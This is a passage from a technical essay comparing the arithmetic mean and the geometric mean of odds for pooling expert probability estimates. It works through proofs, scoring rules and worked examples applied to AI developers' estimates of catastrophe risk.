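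Any probability between two experts' estimates is a weighted average of the two, so we can calculate how much we would have to trust each expert for that average to equal the geometric result. In the table, the first estimate is always 10%.

| Second estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Weight on the 10% estimate that gives the geometric result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.24% | 25% |
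| 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 5.0005% | 0.105% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.00% | 0.00105% | 0.01% |

Seen as a mixture, the geometric mean of odds gives an expert more weight the closer that expert's estimate is to zero, which is Ord's complaint in precise form. The extra weight would be reasonable if people gave tiny probabilities only when they had excellent evidence, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere answered Ord along those lines. He suggested that if two calibrated forecasters disagree so widely, either one of them has in effect seen the outcome or something has gone badly wrong. If the one with the tiny estimate were willing to bet at matching odds, Sempere would give that estimate a lot of weight.

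But a tiny probability can also come from knowing nothing. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a coin that someone will toss 20 times. One expert gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin, while the first says only what anyone would say about an ordinary coin. Similarly, a developer might say 0.1% because nothing has gone badly wrong so far, and a rival might say 10% because it has found a specific way for things to go wrong.

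### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord replied to Sempere that scientists often arrive at tiny probabilities without the evidence to justify them. They build a model, the model gives one in a trillion, and they report one in a trillion. He had set out the problem with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which uses the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its main case. A report that calculates the risk of disaster gives the probability *if its argument is sound*. The probability that a decision needs is

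P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

A risk calculation can be wrong because the theory behind it is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone makes an arithmetical mistake. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated risk. Reducing the calculated figure further would barely change the total, so only a better check on the argument would help.

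This formula is also a mixture, so it supports averaging probabilities, but it doesn't support weighting them equally. Suppose one developer calculates a risk of one in a billion, and you would fall back on a rival's 10% if that calculation were flawed. Taking the plain mean, 5%, amounts to assuming a 50% chance that the calculation is flawed. If you put that chance at 1%, the risk is about 0.1%, and if you put it at one in a thousand, the risk is about 0.01%. All three results are well above the 0.00105% that the geometric mean of odds gives, but the last is only 1/500 of the plain mean. *Probing the Improbable* therefore gives good grounds for setting a minimum for tiny estimates, but much weaker grounds for letting the highest estimate determine the result.

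### Keeping the total the same

The other main argument for the arithmetic mean, which doesn't depend on a mixture, is that it preserves additivity. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. This can fail for pooled probabilities when the geometric mean of odds is applied to one event at a time.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which the geometric mean of odds produces inconsistent probabilities. Exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is about 97.4% instead of 100%. Pooling the experts' odds for "A or B" gives 67.5%, although the pooled probabilities of A and B add up to only 65%. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third.

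The discrepancy can be far larger with catastrophe estimates. Suppose two developers agree that a release has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, but one puts 9% on misuse and 1% on loss of control, while the other puts 1% on misuse and 9% on loss of control. Both rules return 10% if an organiser asks only about the total. If the organiser instead asks about each route separately and adds the pooled results, the arithmetic mean still gives 10% (5% per route), but the geometric mean of odds gives 6.13% (3.06% per route). An organiser using the geometric mean could therefore cut the pooled risk by more than a third just by asking for more detail.

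One defence is to pool the whole list of outcomes and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. For the two developers, this gives 3.125% for each route and 93.75% for no catastrophe. These numbers are consistent, but the total risk is now 6.25%, whereas it would have been 10% if nobody had asked about the routes. The defender of averaging in *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to this dependence on which questions are asked. In the three-event example, rescaling raises A from 32.5% to one third only because someone also asked about B and C, and you could have predicted the rise before hearing any answers.

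The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, with at least three possible outcomes, only weighted arithmetic means meet two conditions: the pooled probability of an event does not depend on how finely the organiser divides up the outcomes, and an event that everyone considers impossible stays impossible. János Aczél and Carl Wagner had reached a similar result in 1980 by requiring that the pooled number for each item depend only on the numbers people give for that item.

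The core of the proof is short. Let F be the rule that turns the developers' probabilities for an event into one number. Take two exclusive events, A and B, and a third outcome, "neither". The pooled probabilities must add up to 1:

F(A) + F(B) + F(neither) = 1

Now treat "A or B" as a single event, for which each developer's probability is the sum of its two separate ones. Then

F(A or B) + F(neither) = 1

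Comparing the two lines shows that F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B). So adding each developer's probabilities for A and B and then pooling the sums gives the same result as pooling first and then adding. The only rules that do this and never produce a negative probability are weighted sums. The weights must add to 1, because an event that every developer gives probability 1 must also have a pooled probability of 1. If the rule treats all developers alike, the weights are equal.

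How much this matters depends on how important additivity is. Sevilla first counted the three-event example against the geometric mean of odds, then changed his mind because merging outcomes isn't a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. An arithmetic mean with fixed weights also lacks external Bayesianity, the property that pooling before or after updating on agreed evidence gives the same result. However, a go or no-go decision requires merging outcomes, because the threshold applies to all the routes to catastrophe together, and developers will differ about which routes to list.

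The arithmetic mean also doesn't preserve everything the developers agree on. Suppose a system has two safeguards that both developers think fail independently. One developer gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing, so a 1% chance that both fail, and the other gives 50% and 25%. The averages are 30% for each safeguard and 13% for both failing, but independence would give 30% of 30%, which is 9%. In a mixture, 13% is right, because the failure of the first safeguard is evidence that the pessimistic developer was right about the second. An organiser who multiplied the two averages would therefore understate the risk.

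### Where averaging goes wrong

One reader used a lottery example to argue against averaging probabilities. Suppose nine people say that a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and a tenth says 10%. The arithmetic mean is 1%, which would make a cheap ticket for a large jackpot a very good investment. If the nine are right, the arithmetic mean is a million times too high, while the geometric mean of odds, about one in 20 million, is only five times too high.

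The reply was that the same ten numbers could come from a different situation. Suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and estimate one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it appears in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 10%. Here the lone high estimate is the one to trust. The arithmetic mean gives the tenth person a one-in-ten chance of being right, which nobody would do in the lottery case because we already know how the odds work.

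Sevilla accepted the mixture argument for the arithmetic mean, but only when pooling models that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, one set of which is true. He preferred the geometric mean of odds for experts who have already weighed each other's arguments, because each expert's estimate allows for the possibility that the others are right and so is not simply the output of one theory. He conceded that his reasons were weaker in the case of experts, and the exchange with Ord left him less confident in that preference.

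Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. It is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the event's long-run frequency.

Each project in a hypothetical series may have two hidden faults. The faults are independent, and each is present half the time. The chance of an accident is 0% with neither fault, 5% with one and 10% with both. One inspector can detect only the first fault, and estimates the chance of an accident at 7.5% if that fault is present and 2.5% if it isn't. A second inspector does the same for the second fault. Both inspectors are perfectly calibrated.

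| What the inspectors say | Arithmetic mean | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 2.5% and 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 7.5% and 7.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

When the inspectors agree, each has found something the other couldn't see, but the average doesn't account for there being two separate findings. The geometric mean of odds has the same flaw: it also returns 2.5% when both inspectors say 2.5%, and 7.5% when both say 7.5%. When they disagree, it gives 4.4%, which is slightly less accurate than the arithmetic mean. So the theorem shows that averaging wastes information when forecasters know different things, but it isn't evidence for using the geometric mean of odds instead.

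It doesn't contradict the mixture argument either, because the two apply to different forecasters. In the game with the 10% and 0.1% coins, suppose one player always says 10% and the other always says 0.1%. Heads comes up 5.05% of the time, so the average of their forecasts is calibrated even though neither player is.

### Do rival developers form a mixture?

Some of the disagreement between AI developers does look like a choice between mutually exclusive theories. One developer may believe that today's methods for controlling AI systems will keep working as the systems become more capable, while another expects them to fail at some point without warning. Only one of them can be right about a given training run. The developers can also read much of each other's published work. If they have done so and their probabilities still differ a hundredfold, missing information probably doesn't fully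 explain the gap.

That still doesn't make their estimates a mixture in the strict sense. Suppose both developers think that a failure of control would lead to catastrophe half the time, and that there is no risk otherwise. The developer who says 10% gives failure a 20% chance, and the one who says 0.1% gives it a 0.2% chance. The true risk is then either 50% or zero, and neither 10% nor 0.1% is the risk under any theory. The developers disagree about how likely the theory that control will fail is, and the organiser still needs a rule for pooling 20% and 0.2%. The mixture argument applies to their estimates only if one developer has judged that theory's probability correctly and the other's judgement adds nothing.

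Developers also hold unpublished evidence, such as internal test results and near misses. To that extent they are more like the two inspectors, and the best answer could lie outside the range of their estimates. Sharing the evidence before anyone gives a number would remove much of this problem. Asking each developer for two separate estimates, the chance that control fails and the chance of catastrophe if it does, would also help show where they disagree.

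If a real disagreement remains after that, the organiser has to decide how likely each side is to have judged correctly. Equal chances give 5.05% for the original pair. If the developer at 10% has only a 30% chance of being the better judge, the result is 3.07%. That chance would have to be about 9.5% to match the 1.04% given by the geometric mean of odds, and the organiser would need a reason to trust the optimistic developer nearly ten times as much as the worried one.

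## When is the geometric mean of odds correct?

An organiser who believes that one developer is right, and can't tell which, should average probabilities. The case for the geometric mean of odds starts from a different picture, in which every developer has seen some evidence about the same step and nobody has judged it perfectly. Evidence is easiest to combine on the log-odds scale because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

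new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log odds = old log odds + log of the likelihood ratio

A finding therefore moves everyone's log odds by the same amount, wherever they started, and the effects of independent findings add up. The change in probability, however, depends on the starting point. A warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises one developer's probability from 0.1% to 0.99% and another's from 10% to 53%.

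Suppose two developers each start with a 1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. One sees reassuring test results with a likelihood ratio of 1/10 and moves to 0.10%. The other sees a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 and moves to 9.2%. The geometric mean of odds is equivalent to 1%, because evidence of equal strength in opposite directions cancels out. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 4.6%, as if the warning had been much stronger than the reassurance.

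If experts start from the same prior (the probability they held before seeing the evidence), averaging their log odds gives the probability someone would reach after seeing evidence of average strength. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, derives this result and then asks why anyone would average evidence instead of adding it. If the two developers had seen separate reassuring results, each of which cut the odds tenfold, the combined odds should be 1 to 9,900, or about 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds would still give 0.10%, which is right only if both developers saw the same results.

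Neyman also describes a model in which a weighted sum of log odds is the best possible forecast. The event has a prior of 50%, and each expert receives a signal from a bell curve centred on a positive number if the event will happen and on the matching negative number if it won't. Suppose two experts are equally good, and their signals have a correlation of 0.5 once the outcome is fixed. Each expert's log odds should then get a weight of 2/3, but the geometric mean of odds gives each a weight of 1/2. A weight of 1/2 is right only when the signals are identical, which means the experts agree. So when equally good experts disagree in this model, the geometric mean of odds is always too close to 50%. Extremizing is meant to correct this.

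### Errors that cancel

A plain average of log odds is better justified if the developers differ mainly because of random error. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* proposed a model in which all the experts have the same prior and the same good evidence, but each also believes some false evidence that is equally likely to point either way. Each estimate is then the true log odds plus noise.

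Suppose the true probability is 1%, half the developers overstate the odds tenfold, and half understate them tenfold. They report 9.2% and 0.10%. The geometric mean of odds gives a pooled probability of exactly 1%. The arithmetic mean gives 4.6%, and adding more developers doesn't bring it closer to 1%.

Alex Mennen, who wrote the essay, replied that the rule fails when there is only one expert. If a lone developer says 1%, and the odds are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the true figure is 0.10% or 9.2%. Without other information, the probability to act on is the average of the two, 4.6%. The reader accepted this but pointed out that averaging log odds would still reach the right answer with enough forecasters.

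Five estimates are too few for their errors to cancel completely. Suppose the spread of the developers' estimates (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%) reflects independent, bell-shaped errors in log odds. The pooled 1.00% is then still uncertain, and an upward error in log odds adds more probability than an equal downward error removes. Allowing for this raises the answer to about 1.4%, roughly half the arithmetic mean of 2.88%. The errors also have to be independent to cancel. If all five developers rely on the same flawed test, averaging their log odds doesn't remove the error it causes.

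### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is external Bayesianity, the property that pooling and updating can happen in either order. The proof for two developers takes a few lines. Let their odds be o₁ and o₂, and suppose both learn of a finding and agree that its likelihood ratio is L. If they update first, their odds become L × o₁ and L × o₂, and the pooled odds are

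√(L × o₁ × L × o₂) = L × √(o₁ × o₂)

If the organiser pools first, the pooled odds are √(o₁ × o₂), and updating multiplies them by L. The result is the same.

With estimates of 0.1% and 10% and a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 10, the two rules give these results:

| Order | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 9.5% | 34.7% |
| Update, then pool | 9.5% | 26.8% |

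Under the arithmetic mean, the group's estimate depends on whether the warning arrived just before or just after the developers sent in their numbers. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, calls this kind of failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule", at least for anyone who expects a group to follow Bayes' rule as a person should.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, considered a group whose members each have a probability distribution for some unknown quantity and agree on the likelihood of the data, meaning how probable the data would be for each possible value. Genest proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the only externally Bayesian formula for pooling their distributions is the logarithmic pool, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1.

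The conditions matter because the theorem doesn't single out the geometric mean of odds for a yes-or-no question. The median is also externally Bayesian in that case. Shared evidence multiplies everybody's odds by the same number, so the developer with the median estimate before the update still has it afterwards. For the five estimates above, the median goes from 1% to 9.2% whether the developers update before or after pooling. The highest estimate is externally Bayesian for the same reason. Genest, McConway and Schervish's *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* later characterised all the externally Bayesian rules and gave conditions under which the group's opinion takes the geometric form. Dietrich's framework assumes more than two possible states of the world. For the single question of whether a step ends in catastrophe, external Bayesianity counts against the arithmetic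 mean with equal weights, but it gives no reason to choose between the geometric mean of odds and the median.

Mennen thinks that external Bayesianity is a fault in any rule that keeps the weights equal. New evidence is evidence about the experts as well as the event, because some of them will have expected it more than others. Suppose the warning sign appears in 50% of cases that end in catastrophe and 5% of cases that don't. The developer at 10% then gave it a 9.5% chance of appearing, and the developer at 0.1% gave it about 5.0%. If they began with equal chances of being right, the developer at 10% now has a 65% chance. Averaging the updated estimates with weights of 65% and 35% gives 34.7%, the same as pooling before the update. The arithmetic mean is therefore externally Bayesian too if the organiser revises the weights, and the 26.8% in the table comes from failing to revise them. The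 same revision breaks the external Bayesianity of the geometric mean of odds, because the pool after the update becomes 17.8% instead of 9.5%.

Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but replied that just pooling a set of estimates provides no such evidence. That is a fair defence of equal weights for a panel that meets once, but such a panel never updates its pooled estimate, so external Bayesianity is of little use to it.

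The property also covers only evidence that every developer sees and interprets in the same way. If only the developer at 0.1% sees the warning sign, its own odds rise tenfold but the pooled odds rise by a factor of only √10, which takes the pooled probability from 1.04% to 3.2%. If everyone had seen the sign, the pooled probability would be 9.5%. Dietrich shows that public and private information require different geometric rules, and notes that on a strict view two people almost never learn exactly the same thing. Two witnesses who see the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles, and the information held by developers with unpublished test results differs much more.

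### The insider's low estimate

In Sevilla's most intuitive example, a fairly uncertain outsider says 10%, and an insider with privileged information gives a very low probability. Sevilla argued that the pooled estimate should be noticeably different if the insider says 0.01% instead of 0.1%, because the lower number reflects stronger evidence. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.05% to 5.005%.

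Mennen objected that the example assumes the more extreme expert knows more. Neither rule uses that information, but the assumption favours whichever rule gives the more extreme answer. If you knew who the insider was, you wouldn't weight the two experts equally. If the insider knows everything the outsider knows and more, the insider's estimate should replace the outsider's, and the answer would be 0.1% or 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds is still about 10 or 33 times too high, compared with 50 or 500 times for the arithmetic mean.

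Sevilla replied that the example works as well if both experts are equally knowledgeable, since ignoring the size of a low estimate still discards information. This is less convincing, because without the assumption that the insider knows more, the low estimate may be the one made carelessly. Mennen accepted that people with extreme estimates may often know more in practice, but suspected that the geometric mean of odds still gives their estimates too much weight.

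One of Mennen's readers built a simulation in which extreme estimates tend to come from better-informed people. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up and down as evidence arrives, until the event either happens or doesn't. Each expert sees the probability once, at a random moment, and reports it. The experts are perfectly calibrated. The best forecast would copy the most recent report, but neither the experts nor the organiser know which one that is. Since the probability tends to drift away from 50% over time, the more extreme reports are more likely to be recent. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by a larger margin when the probability was more volatile.

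A simplified version, in which the probability starts at 50% and jumps once to either 10% or 90%, shows why. If one expert says 50% and the other says 10%, the second must have looked after the jump, so the right answer is 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 25%, and the arithmetic mean gives 30%. Both are too high, but the geometric mean is closer.

Mennen first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after the reader explained the model further. The reader's own caveats are more serious. Anyone can devise a toy example that favours a particular rule, and such models are weak evidence about which rule works in practice. This model's result also depends on the probability starting at 50%. If the probability instead starts at 0.1% and jumps to either 10% or zero, an expert who says 10% looked later than one who says 0.1%. The right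 answer is therefore 10%, and the arithmetic mean (5.05%) is much closer to it than the geometric mean of odds (1.04%).

### What the scoring rules reward

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) justifies the geometric mean of odds without assuming anything about the experts' evidence. It matches a pooling rule to each proper scoring rule, which is a way of grading forecasts so that people expect to do best by reporting honestly. It matches the arithmetic mean to the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the geometric mean of odds to the log score.

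Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and you have to submit your own forecast. You could pick an expert at random and copy their answer. The table compares the average penalty for doing that with the penalty for pooling.

| Score and forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, random expert | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier, arithmetic mean (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Log, random expert | 1.498 | 0.399 |
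| Log, geometric mean of odds (25%) | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean improves on a random expert by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 35% would improve by about 0.11 if the event happened, but by less than 0.01 if it didn't. No other forecast guarantees an improvement as large as 0.04. Under the log score, the geometric mean of odds guarantees the largest improvement, about 0.11. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that both results hold for any number of experts and any fixed weights.

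The guarantee is about the worst-case improvement in log score, so it doesn't show which pooled number is closer to the truth. For 0.1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds improves the log score by 0.043 whether or not there is a catastrophe. The arithmetic mean improves it by only 0.001 if there is no catastrophe, but by 1.62 if there is one. On average, the arithmetic mean scores better whenever the true probability is above about 2.6%, so someone who already knew whether it was above or below that could choose between the two means without relying on the guarantee.

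Neyman and Roughgarden argue that the choice of pooling rule, like the choice of scoring rule, should depend on which differences between forecasts matter. Choosing the log score means treating 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while choosing the Brier score means treating them as nearly the same. One of Mennen's readers offered a similar rule of thumb, which is to average on the natural scale of the quantity you care about. For a bet, that scale is probability, but for forecasts graded by accuracy the reader preferred log odds.

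By that rule of thumb, a decision based on expected harm calls for the arithmetic mean. But the scale on which harm adds up may differ from the one on which developers make errors. In the earlier example with noisy estimates, the best method uses both scales. The organiser averages the log odds so that the errors cancel, then averages over the remaining uncertainty on the probability scale, which raises the estimate from 1.00% to 1.4%.

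### Averaging samples

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg look at what pooling does to the data behind people's opinions. Suppose you toss a coin 100 times and get 70 heads, and a colleague tosses it another 100 times and gets 30. You both began by treating every possible bias (the coin's chance of landing heads) as equally likely, and each of you now has a probability distribution over the bias. The arithmetic mean of your distributions has two humps, near 30% and 70%. But together you got 100 heads in 200 tosses, which points to a bias near 50%.

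Geometric pooling produces a single hump at 50%, the same distribution one person would have after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. In general, pooling two people's distributions this way is the same as averaging their samples, so it gets the proportion of heads right but counts only half the data. With 50 people, it would count only a fiftieth.

Multiplying the distributions without taking a root keeps all the data, but it counts earlier data again each time the same people pool. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who each toss once, pool, toss again and pool again. One gets a head and then a tail, and the other gets two tails. Without the root, they end up with the beliefs they would have after two heads in six tosses, although they have seen one head in four. Geometric pooling preserves the true proportion however often they pool, but it leaves them with too little confidence.

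This supports geometric pooling of whole distributions over a failure rate, but developers who each give a single probability haven't supplied such distributions. For a single event, such as the next coin toss, the same reasoning can favour the arithmetic mean. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that when two people have samples of equal size and share a prior from the Beta family, geometrically pooling their distributions over the coin's bias gives a probability of heads on the next toss that is exactly the *arithmetic* mean of their two probabilities.

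The difference can be large. Suppose two developers each run 998 small trials of the same safeguard, having started with the view that every failure rate was equally likely. One sees no failures and puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 0.1%. The other sees 99 failures and says 10%. Together they have seen 99 failures in 1,996 trials, which gives 5.005%. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, is almost exactly right, and the geometric mean of odds, 1.04%, is far too low. (In practice, results this different should make both developers check that they tested the same thing.)

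### How the list of outcomes changes the answer

Geometric pooling looks most impressive when experts have ruled out different possibilities. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. Another expert checks under the second bed, also sees nothing, and assigns probabilities in the same way. Taken together, their checks mean the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. Averaging the probabilities leaves the third bed at 49.98%, while geometric pooling over all three beds raises it to 94.6%.

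But this works only if the organiser asks about every bed. If the organiser asks only whether the monster is under the third bed, both experts say 49.98%, so both pooling rules give 49.98% too. The organiser never learns what each expert has ruled out.

Mennen's three-event example showed that, after rescaling, the pooled probability of one outcome depends on how the organiser divides up the others. Splitting an outcome into parts can lower its pooled probability but never raise it, while splitting the alternatives can raise it but never lower it.

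Whoever writes the questions can therefore change the pooled risk substantially. For the two developers who agreed on a total risk of 10%, listing misuse and loss of control separately cut the pooled risk to 6.25%. An organiser could instead raise it by splitting the safe outcomes. Suppose one developer gives an 80% chance that the system never attempts anything dangerous and a 10% chance that safeguards stop an attempt, while the other reverses those figures. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes then gives a 15% risk of catastrophe, although both developers still say 10%.

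A defender can reply that the extra detail sometimes contains real evidence, as it does with the beds. Suppose both developers started with odds of 9 to 9 to 90 for misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe. One then found evidence that made loss of control nine times less likely relative to the other outcomes, and the other found equally strong evidence against misuse. The first would now put misuse at 9% and loss of control at 1%, and the second would put them at 1% and 9%. These are the estimates that pool to 6.25%. If the findings are independent, combining them gives odds of 1 to 1 to 90, a total risk of 2.2%. Pooling the detailed estimates therefore moved the answer from 10% in the right direction, but not far enough. If the developers had found no evidence and only had different hunches about the likelier route, there would be no reason to move from 10%.

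The organiser can't tell these cases apart from the percentages alone. Pettigrew and Weisberg make the related point that, in one case where geometric pooling recovers everybody's evidence perfectly, each person has to report a probability for every possible sequence of tosses. Other rules also recover the evidence perfectly in that case, including one based on the harmonic mean. People would also find it easier to say what they had seen than to report all those probabilities.

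## Can a rule be chosen without knowing what the estimates rest on?

Suppose two developers began with the same prior, each then saw evidence that the other didn't, and they now report 0.1% and 10%. If the two sets of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives a single right answer, and it usually isn't either average. Each developer's odds already include the prior odds, so multiplying the two together counts the prior twice, and the organiser has to divide it out once:

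combined odds = (o₁ × o₂) / prior odds

For 0.1% and 10%, the product of the odds is 1/8,991, and the rest depends on the prior.

| Shared prior | Effect of the evidence behind the 0.1% | Effect of the evidence behind the 10% | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Raised the odds 10-fold | Raised the odds 1,111-fold | 52.7% |
| 0.1% | None | Raised the odds 111-fold | 10% |
| 1% | Cut the odds 10-fold | Raised the odds 11-fold | 1.09% |
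| 10% | Cut the odds 111-fold | None | 0.1% |
| 50% | Cut the odds 999-fold | Cut the odds 9-fold | 0.011% |

A report equal to the prior carries no evidence, so which developer has learned something depends on the prior. If both began at 0.1%, the developer still at 0.1% has found nothing and the organiser should adopt the other's 10%, whereas the organiser should adopt 0.1% if both began at 10%. In the first and last rows, both developers moved from the prior in the same direction, and the right answer lies outside the range of their reports.

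Either average can be right by luck, depending on the developers' prior. The geometric mean of odds is exact if the prior was 1.04%, because the two pieces of evidence then cancel, and the arithmetic mean is exact if it was about 0.21%. The reports don't show which prior the developers had.

With five developers the prior matters even more, because the organiser has to divide by the prior odds four times. For estimates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, a prior of 1% gives a combined probability of 0.99%. Halving the prior to 0.5% raises it to 14.1%, and doubling the prior to 2% lowers it to 0.06%. Few people could claim to know the prior probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of two.

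### What independent evidence means

The formula requires the two developers' evidence to be independent given whether the catastrophe happens. That is, if you already knew whether it would happen, learning one developer's evidence would not help you predict the other's. Evidence from entirely separate tests can fail this condition.

Neyman gives an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a practice toss land heads, and each reports a 2/3 chance that tomorrow's toss will too. The right pooled estimate is 2/3 if they saw the same practice toss and 3/4 if they saw different ones. The formula above gives 80%, which is too high in both cases. When the practice tosses are different, it overshoots because both depend on the coin's bias, so they remain related even after you fix how tomorrow's toss lands.

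With small probabilities the error can be very large. In the earlier example, two developers each ran 998 trials of a safeguard and reported 0.1% and 10%. Their combined data gave 5.005%, but multiplying their odds, with the 50% prior they started from, gives 0.011%, about 450 times too low. Multiplying odds is therefore unsafe when the evidence is test results about a failure rate, as much of a developer's evidence probably would be.

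### Findings that matter only together

Toby Ord used three playing cards to show that no average can be right in general. A dealer gives a Jack, a Queen and a King to players A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately tell you the chance that C will win. Both say 50%. Either would have said 0% if they held the King, so C must have it, and the right answer is 100%. But every average of 50% and 50% is 50%. The formula for combining independent evidence, which allows for the prior of one in three, is also wrong, because it gives 67%.

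Sevilla replied that the players' beliefs depend on each other in an unusual way, but something similar could happen with an AI system. Suppose a release ends in catastrophe if and only if the system has two faults, and each fault independently has a 10% chance of being present. The prior probability of catastrophe is then 1%. One developer finds the first fault and reports 10%, and another finds the second fault and also reports 10%. Together, their findings make catastrophe certain, but both averages give 10%, and the formula for independent evidence gives 55%.

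Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by assuming diminishing returns, which means that the more experts you have heard from, the less another one helps. In Neyman's basic version, a new expert's information must reduce the expected squared error of the best forecast by no more for a group of experts than for any smaller group within it. In the card game, the expected error starts at 0.222. Learning A's card reduces it by 0.056, and then learning B's card reduces it by 0.167, three times as much, so the condition fails. In the example with two faults, checking for the second fault helps ten times as much as checking for the first.

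The condition holds when two experts have seen the same thing, because the second expert adds no information. It also holds when the unknown quantity is a sum of independent pieces and each expert sees some of them. Sevilla considers it a reasonable assumption for forecasting in general. It seems less safe for AI catastrophe, because developers use several safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause one. If a catastrophe requires several failures at once, discovering one matters more when you already know about the others.

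Neyman and Roughgarden calculated how far an organiser who knows the prior and accepts a stronger form of the condition should move an average away from the prior to get the best worst-case guarantee. With two experts, the pooled estimate should be 1.29 times as far from the prior as the plain average is. Sevilla suggested applying the same factor to log odds, which their proof doesn't cover. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, that gives 2.05% if the prior was 0.1% and 0.53% if it was 10%. Fully independent evidence would give 10% and 0.1% respectively. With this method, the organiser still needs a prior but doesn't have to say how the evidence overlaps.

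### What the wrong rule costs

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) measures what happens when someone uses a rule in the wrong situation. It simulates several "worlds", each specifying how two reports and an outcome come about, and works out which rule gives the exact probability in each.

Tammet and colleagues used a betting game to measure the cost of the other rules. In each round, a bettor divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability, and the winning side pays even odds. The cost of a rule is how much more slowly the bettor's money grows than that of someone who knows the true probability, measured in bits per round, where one bit is a factor of two. This equals the expected increase in the log score, with logarithms to base 2.

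| World | Exact rule | Cost of arithmetic mean | Cost of geometric mean of odds | Cost of multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One of two reports applies, with equal chances | Arithmetic mean | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| 2. Independent evidence, prior of 50% | Multiplying odds | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 3. As in world 2, but both sources report twice the log odds their evidence justifies | Geometric mean of odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

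A loss of 0.089 bits per round leaves the bettor with 54% of the better-informed bettor's money after ten rounds, and 1/478 of it after 100. Averaging loses a lot when the reports are calibrated and rest on independent evidence, as in world 2, and multiplying loses a lot in the other two worlds. Choosing the wrong one of the two averages loses much less. The prior also matters. In a variant of world 2 with a prior of 30%, multiplying the odds without dividing out the prior loses 0.056 bits per round.

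Most reports in these simulations are far from the range that matters for catastrophe. In world 1 they run from 15% to 90%, and in world 2 from 5% to 95%. Doubling the log odds in world 3 stretches the range to roughly 0.3% to 99.7%, so a few reports fall below 1%, but the event still happens half the time.

Applying the same measure to reports of 0.1% and 10% gives a different picture.

| Where the two reports come from | True probability | Cost of arithmetic mean | Cost of geometric mean of odds |
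|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture with equal chances | 5.05% | 0 | 0.058 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 1.04% | 1.04% | 0.035 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 0.1% | 10% | 0.029 | 0.203 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 10% | 0.1% | 0.068 | 0.010 |

Using the geometric mean of odds for a mixture now costs roughly thirty times as much as it did in world 1. Neither average is consistently cheaper, and the two rows at the bottom differ only in the prior. (Bits per round also describe a game that someone can play many times, which nobody can do with a catastrophe.)

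The geometric mean of odds is exact only under quite special conditions. Tammet and colleagues list the case in which both sources repeat the same evidence, but then their reports are equal and the arithmetic mean is exact too. In World 3, the two rules give different answers. There, 1.04% is right only if both developers began at 50% and had evidence that justified 3.1% and 25%, which they exaggerated to 0.1% and 10%. Developers may well be overconfident, but it would be a coincidence if they were so by exactly that factor. The remaining case, averaging two equal samples, concerns whole distributions over a failure rate.

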